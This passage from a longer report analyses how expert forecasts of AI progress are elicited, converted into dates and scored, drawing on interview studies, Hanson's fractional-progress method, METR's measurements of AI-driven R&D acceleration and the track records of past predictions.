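Follow-up questions drew out forecasts that people hadn't given in response to general ones. One doctoral student didn't think current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, which sounds like a long timeline. When asked for milestones, the same student suggested AI finding ways to make the first stage of model training significantly more efficient, and expected this within one or two years. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so the deadline would be about September 2027. "Significantly"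 still needs a number, but this answer is much closer to a scorable forecast than the student's general skepticism.

A milestone can also connect a loose impression to a measurement. One company researcher proposed watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, and guessed that the length of task AI could handle would need to double five more times to reach that point. The researcher assumed each doubling would take four months, so AI would reach the milestone in 20 months, around spring 2027. The date depends on that pace continuing, but anyone can check whether the prediction comes true.

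Other suggestions included an AI that trains a small language model almost entirely by itself, and one that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Sarma and colleagues suggest milestones that should make planners reconsider a long timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

However, a more precise statement can miss what the vague one meant. A forecasting researcher in the interviews, discussing thresholds for regulation, said that the more concrete a threshold is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract danger behind it. Similarly, an AI could pass a forecast's milestone of writing 10,000 perfect lines of routine code and still be useless at choosing which experiment to run. Asking about several milestones reduces this problem, because one AI is less likely to pass all of them without the broader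 ability.

Written scenarios give experts something specific to disagree with. Field and colleagues asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, summarized it for those who hadn't, and asked how it compared with what they expected. If an expert thinks that the scenario's AI researchers are plausible but would run out of computing power, the interviewer learns more than they would from a date. Sarma and colleagues also prefer scenarios for planning, and would rather officials prepare for several plausible futures than argue over exact probabilities. But a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Every added detail is another thing that has to come true, so someone still has to estimate a scenario's probability before using it in a forecast.

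Interviews create a conversion problem of their own, since somebody has to sort hours of talk into categories such as "sees a clear path" and "sees major obstacles". Two people can read the same transcript differently, just as they can read "probably" differently. The usual safeguard is for several readers to sort the transcripts independently and then measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

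κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 20 of 25 transcripts (80%) and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Field and colleagues skipped this step. The first author alone identified the themes, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts. Some of their counts don't match well. According to their summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced systems to be reserved for internal use, but in the chart on nearly the same question, only half of the 20 with a clear answer did. In one passage, all but one participant accepted that AI could improve itself without human help, but in another, two clearly rejected the idea. Slightly different questions might explain both discrepancies, but a second reader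 would probably have noticed them. The exact counts are less trustworthy than the reasoning in the quotations. Two earlier interview studies that Field and colleagues cite had only eight and five participants, so their counts would be even less reliable as a guide to the profession.

### The case against numbers

Many experts avoid numbers on purpose. Budescu notes that most people avoid precise values because these can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and *Verbal probabilities* mentions a related worry about an "illusion of rigor". One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The worry is reasonable for AI timelines, because if a journalist turns an expert's hunch into "a 70% chance by 2036", readers may think it was calculated.

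But an expert can give a number without claiming much precision. "Between 40% and 80%" conveys vagueness better than "likely" does because everyone can see how wide the range is. Budescu and colleagues found that people who saw narrower ranges next to the words also had narrower ranges in mind. Kent partly accepted the objection. His first chart had eleven grades of probability, and he cut it to five after deciding that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions.

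Vague words also conceal disagreement, and institutions sometimes value them for that reason. Budescu and colleagues observe that verbal terms let the IPCC bridge differences among its authors. That makes a joint report easier to publish, but it can also hide the disagreement from the group itself. Members of Kent's board approved the same sentence without noticing that some of them thought an attack unlikely and others thought it very likely. The 1,171 employees who signed a statement containing "could be close" may differ just as much. If each had added a probability and a year, the public would know whether they agreed.

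Forecasts made only in words also can't be scored. If an expert says that AGI will "probably" arrive by 2030 and it doesn't, they can fairly defend that single forecast by saying that "probably" never meant "certainly". Even with a hundred such forecasts, no one can check the expert's calibration, as they could with numerical forecasts, until someone fixes what "probably" means. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all of the intelligence organizations that adopted a policy on communicating probability chose standardized words. Standards differ between organizations, however. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60% to 90% for NATO and 66% to 100% for the IPCC.

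The objection is strongest when an expert has no odds in mind and would only invent a percentage if pressed. Kent kept the word "possible" for such cases, and a forecaster who hears it used that way should record no probability, rather than 50%. In his survey, Wark recorded the midpoint of any range a respondent marked. He noted that this method would have recorded Kent's own reading of "possible", anywhere from 10% to 90%, as 50%.

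## Can a sense of the pace of progress be turned into a date?

Researchers who have no idea when AI will match people may still have a sense of how fast their own field is moving. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson proposed a simple way to turn that sense into a date. Hanson is an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference in his old field, probabilistic reasoning, and estimated how much of the distance to human level it had covered in the previous twenty years. He guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

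If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes

T / f

years, of which T have already passed. Covering 5% in twenty years implies 20/0.05, or 400 years in all, with 380 still to go. Covering 10% implies 200 years in all, with 180 to go. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress", and perhaps many centuries.

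### Asking researchers how far they have come

Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He limited it to people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked about each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could look back and pick out an area that happened to do well. These are some of the answers:

| Expert | Year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
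|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not stated |
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not stated |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early vision processing | 5% | Slower |
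| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not stated |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the formula to about 15 such answers. The median wait was 372 years from 2020, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies.

The 2016 round of ESPAI included a version of the question. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance from its starting point to human level it had covered in that time. From 107 answers, AI Impacts calculated a median wait of 36 years from 2020, or until 2056, which is about a tenth of the wait in Hanson's survey. The median answer to ESPAI's direct question about the year with a 50% chance of HLMI was also 2056.

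The match is less impressive than it looks because the 36-year figure depends heavily on who happened to reply. Answers from the 69 people with less than ten years in their area implied a wait of 24 years. Answers from the 38 with at least ten years implied 86, and those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. A survey with more veterans would have produced a much later date.

AI Impacts suggests that progress may have sped up, so newcomers have seen only the fast part, or that newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. Rounding could also contribute. Someone three years into a field that covers 5% of the distance every twenty years should answer 0.75%. If they write 10% because it seems modest, the formula implies a wait of only 27 years.

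### A distance nobody can measure

The formula works only if the total distance to the goal is known. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the full size of some problems, including self-driving cars and human-level AI, becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. If researchers believe they have covered 10% of the distance in 20 years and then discover that it is twice as long as they thought, they have covered only 5%. The estimated wait rises from 180 years to 380, even though their research has not slowed.

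Turning a pace into a date also requires a scale for measuring distance. At the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, but only 7.9% described something important in the video. The program was about a quarter of the way to perfect descriptions by the first measure and less than a tenth of the way by the second. The last few percent might also be harder than everything before them. Cardie and Kautz had no agreed scale for language either. The formula turns Cardie's 20% into a wait of 80 years and Kautz's 10% into 180.

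Getting a single date also requires combining the estimates for different subfields. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the slowest subfield would set the date, and Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of nearly 4,000 years. Still, one advance can move several subfields forward, since the same language model can now translate, answer questions and write software. The ESPAI answers were inconsistent about how subfields relate to the whole field. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied that it would reach human level twelve years sooner than answers about a narrow subfield did, although the whole can hardly get there before its parts.

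### What acceleration does to the date

Constant speed is the assumption that matters most. In the 2016 ESPAI, 67% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. If speed doubles every d years, both in the past and in the future, the remaining wait is

d × log₂[1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (1 − 2^(−T/d))]

With T at twenty years, this gives:

| Distance covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
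|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 years | 49 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 68 years | 39 years | 21 years |
| 1% | 1,980 years | 113 years | 62 years | 33 years |

Cutting the fraction from 10% to 1% makes the wait eleven times as long if speed is constant, but only about twice as long if speed doubles every five years. In the second case, the fraction Hanson asked for matters less than the rate of acceleration. He and AI Impacts asked only whether progress had become faster or slower, not by how much.

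Acceleration also explains how a newcomer and a veteran can disagree even if both are right about what they saw. In the 10% row, if speed doubles every five years, someone who joined five years ago has seen the field cover 5.6% of the distance that remained when they joined. The constant-speed formula then gives a wait of 84 years for the newcomer and 180 for the veteran. If the acceleration continues, the actual wait will be 16 years.

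Hanson's forecast was conditional on rates of progress staying the same, and they changed. At a constant pace, Cardie's answer would put language processing about a third of the way to human level by 2026, and Kautz's would put it around 15% of the way. Those figures are hard to reconcile with programs that hold long conversations, translate well and write working software. Experts have continued to underestimate the pace. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

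The constant-speed forecast was already odd in 2012, because progress had depended on rapidly growing computing power. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. A field that needed a thousandfold increase to cover 5% of the distance to human-level AI would need nineteen more such increases to cover the rest, a factor of 10^57. Nobody expects hardware to improve that much. Steady progress for four centuries is therefore one of the less likely outcomes, though human-level AI isn't necessarily near, since progress could also slow when computing power stops growing.

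### How much faster do people work with AI?

A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly progress is speeding up. One possible cause is AI helping researchers with their own work, which they experience directly. In early 2025 METR, an evaluation organization, tested how well people judge how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers of major open-source projects listed 246 real tasks of an hour or two each and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use it.

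The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks on which they could use AI had taken 19% longer. The blogger Philipp Dubach notes that the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight. Even then, the developers would have been off by more than twenty percentage points and would have mistaken a slowdown for a speedup.

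The slowdown itself is out of date. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than the experiment could detect. According to Dubach, the follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but 30 to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

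Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts four of them to fifteen minutes but doesn't affect the other six. AI saves three hours out of ten. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the experiment, it measures no saving. So people who have come to rely on AI are the hardest to study this way, and self-reports may be the only evidence about them.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It tried to improve on the usual question about speed by asking how much more *value* people produced with AI. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the speedup adds little value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times.

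Those answers may be too high as well. Looking back to March 2025, around the time of the trial that measured a slowdown, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

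Anthropic has asked its employees similar questions. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they estimated a typical productivity gain of 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4x with Claude Mythos, a later model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the second figure and asks Anthropic's leaders to define exactly what they think has become faster. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and thought the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

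### From faster work to faster progress

Even an accurate report of faster work doesn't establish the pace of AI progress. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half their time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55% of the time it used to, so they work about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, they would only work twice as fast. A comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa makes a similar point about product development, where easier coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't help it think of good ones.

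Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experimental computing power matter equally. In this model, multiplying labor by some factor while computing power stays the same multiplies the rate of discovery by the square root of that factor. Progress comes not only from better algorithms but also from companies training models with more computing power each year.

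Suppose algorithms and training compute each contribute half of progress, and AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive. The rate of algorithmic discovery rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Overall progress becomes 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.2 times as fast. In METR's survey, people who reported working three times as fast typically claimed at most a doubling in value. A forecaster who takes "three times as fast" to mean "three times the progress" could therefore be badly wrong.

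The calculation also works backwards. For progress to double under the same assumptions, discovery must become three times as fast and labor nine times as productive. Cotra estimates a gain of roughly 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that this fits Anthropic staff's informal reports of a 12-fold gain. But her estimate is very uncertain, and people tend to overrate their own gains, so the agreement may be partly luck.

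Every step depends on how easily one input can replace another. If experiments need a fixed amount of computing power, extra labor soon becomes useless. The research organization Forethought lists this need for computing power as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress. The other is the months it can take to train each new model. Forethought thinks both would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, since better algorithms can also make experiments and training runs more efficient.

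METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this link in a pilot survey, published in August 2025 as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, which they defined as two years with as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, the amount of computing power that would have produced the same improvement without better algorithms.

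The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then answered again, supposing that by 2027 AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. Either the experts already expected such AI or they thought it irrelevant, and the medians don't show which. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks barely changed either group's forecasts, partly because many participants already expected it.

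The experts thought the pace of progress would more likely than not triple if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. So even people who agree about what AI can do may disagree about how much it will speed up progress. There were only eight experts, so replacing one or two of them might have changed these medians noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

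### Measuring acceleration inside the companies

In autumn 2026, evaluators and companies tried to measure the acceleration directly instead of inferring it from researchers' impressions. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

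The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models already do so well on many of the benchmarks that those benchmarks can measure little further improvement.

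METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

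Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says they also include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The public therefore has partly a measurement and partly expert testimony from people who saw more. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest: one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

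Anthropic's statements changed over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

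In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore largely a forecast by the company's own experts, although a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement.

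By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The 88% figure measures autonomy, and AI can make people much faster without working alone. The steady index is better evidence against acceleration, but it is Google's own index and need not rise at the same rate as Anthropic's.

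Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He also credited it for a faster release schedule (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both of Google's accounts could be true if AI had become an important contributor without raising the overall rate of progress, or if the situation had changed since the report. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it at least rested on a measured trend, while the interview offered an executive's impression.

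A date depends on the shape of the acceleration as well as the current speed. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data quite well.

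Suppose a milestone was ten years away at the old pace. A single jump worth one year of progress would leave nine years to wait, and a lasting rise to 1.9 times the old pace would leave a little over five. If the pace started at 1.9 times the old one and then doubled every year, the wait would be just over two years. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that scarce computing power will hold research back, but not the possibility that it will do so later. About a year of faster progress isn't enough to show which of the three paths Anthropic is on.

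## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

In the 1960s, leading researchers expected human-level AI decades too early. Since 2022, experts have mostly expected smaller advances, such as AI passing a difficult test, to take longer than they did. Nobody can check today's forecasts of human-level AI yet, so evidence of their reliability comes from old forecasts whose deadlines have passed and recent forecasts of nearer events.

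### Early forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon had made a similar mistake in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

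These forecasts may not be typical, because people remember them partly for how badly they failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a fairer sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Few predictors had stated a median, so Armstrong and Sotala chose the year that seemed to fit each text best. Over a third of these dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in every decade predict human-level AI in about twenty years, their predictions reflect habit more than knowledge.

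Most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so few could be checked for accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala instead compared the experts' dates with non-experts' and found no clear difference. The experts' dates also resembled those of predictions that had already failed. These findings suggested that experts had little special insight.

But the comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet mistake, which AI Impacts later discovered and Armstrong and Sotala accepted. The column thought to mark experts recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, with "expert authority" as one of several options, so an expert who had used a model would have counted as a non-expert. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, researchers working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than most people outside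 the field. These differences undermine the claim that experts and amateurs give the same dates, though they don't show which group was right.

The original claim still circulates. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, an article about the 2023 ESPAI, reports that research from 2012 found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's, but it doesn't name the research. If that research is Armstrong and Sotala's paper, the article repeats the mistaken comparison and also assumes that the two groups were equally accurate because they predicted similar dates.

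### A tournament with answers

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, is easier to grade, because its 169 participants gave numerical forecasts on questions with fixed deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Four of the results concern tests of AI, and both groups had considered all four unlikely:

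| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

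Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster technological change in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI and less accurate about climate. They would probably have finished ahead of the superforecasters in a tournament with more AI questions.

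Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

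The simple methods had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They also can't replace experts on every question, because extending a trend requires past measurements, and there is no agreed series of measurements for the distance to human-level AI.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts three years after the XPT, when they could see how quickly language models were improving, but many still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

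The panel also underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the programming test on which AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast soon after they made it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

However, a reader commented on the institute's report that the problem set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the whole jump came from four extra problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set that size. With so few problems, a little luck can change a score by many percentage points. The forecast question also counts the best score on any version of the test, so a later, worse result can't cancel a lucky one. The experts' forecasts were wrong, but the size of the error is a poor measure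 of how badly they misjudged AI's programming ability.

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey, an enthusiastic group with a median HLMI date of 2030, came closer. They made their forecasts around the beginning of 2025 for the end of that year. Epoch AI reports how they did:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
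| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five tests, the group was nearly right about two, a little too high on one and too low on two. Its accurate median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that 24% already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those who answered before the announcement.

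Forecasters may have missed on Cybench partly because they misjudged how AI companies would behave, rather than what AI could do. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Published scores depend on what companies choose to test and publish as well as on what their models can do, so forecasters have to predict both.

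The survey probably misled forecasters a little about revenue by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure, since tripling it gives only $19.2 billion.

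Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate. The outcome alone is weak evidence of that, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but respondents' written reasons also support it, because many doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help.

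### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

In their report on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues summarize the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. They describe the first three rounds of the survey as very similar, and the 2024 wording was probably much the same. AI passed even if the plural "problems" means that one success isn't enough. The solution that OpenAI published was to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and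 by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The survey asked about feasibility, which is an easier standard to meet than an actual solution, so AI may have reached the milestone even before September 2026.

The forecast seems to have moved in the wrong direction between the last two rounds. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to do the task by 2050. A year later, the expected date was around 2054, even though AI had improved in the meantime. The change may be noise, because different people answered in each round and only around 250 researchers gave a date for each task in 2023. Still, it gives no sign that researchers had noticed how close the milestone was.

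How surprised should they have been? A median date of 2054 doesn't mean that they thought 2026 impossible. If the yearly chance were constant, a median wait of 30 years would give the probability of success within the first 1.75 years as

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30)

or about 4%. Forecasters who answered later, and in some cases had a looser event in mind, were also doubtful. LEAP asked in 2025 when AI would solve a Millennium problem *or substantially assist* in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert forecast of 60% by 2040. The experts' median for 2027 was only 10%. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

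His explanation is more useful than the number. He had expected AI to do well on hard problems with known answers but to struggle much more when it needed a new idea, and that gap was smaller than he thought. He also names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

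The mathematics result shows that researchers badly misjudged one very difficult intellectual task, but it doesn't establish that the survey's HLMI date is also decades too late. HLMI depends on every task, including physical ones, and progress can come in an unexpected order. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and ten years longer for it to solve the famous mathematics problems. Robotics doesn't appear to have had a comparable breakthrough. To know how far to move the HLMI date, a forecaster would also have to know whether researchers misjudged the remaining tasks.

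### Were company leaders right?

In Todd's October 2026 comparison of about 18 months of forecasts, the public, superforecasters and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, and mostly only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who heard a leader predict an event in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

This standard is generous to the leaders, because an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. A one-year error is small compared with the decades by which researchers misjudged the mathematics problem, but it matters to a company or ministry that spends money based on the original date. The correction also may not work over longer periods. If a leader predicts AGI in five years, multiplying the wait by up to three gives a range of five to 15 years.

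A stricter count is less favorable to company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had been decided by September 2026. Only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The fourth was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

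The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. In the ledger, a prediction counts as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd's rule allows an extra year. The ledger's predictions were also chosen for being the "loudest", and bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely. Five verdicts are too few to rank anyone, but they are a reason not to treat company leaders as the group that got AI right.

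Todd also scores his own forecasts. He chose which ones to discuss and, for the informal ones, decided what counted as on track. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so he has a reason to find that critics of short timelines were wrong. But he reports his failures prominently, and his formal forecasts come from a panel that recorded them in advance. The outcome fell within his range for three of the five he assesses and far above it for the other two.

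Even that record is hard to judge. If each of his five ranges was meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, and the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. So his two misses don't show that he was overconfident. Their direction is more informative than their number, because both forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

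Todd gives two reasons for this. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to think of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when early on they often grow by a fixed multiple. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives 25% three years later, while doubling every year gives 80%. The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%, but forecasts made by adding points will be far too low for much of the rise. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

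### Caution did better on the economy

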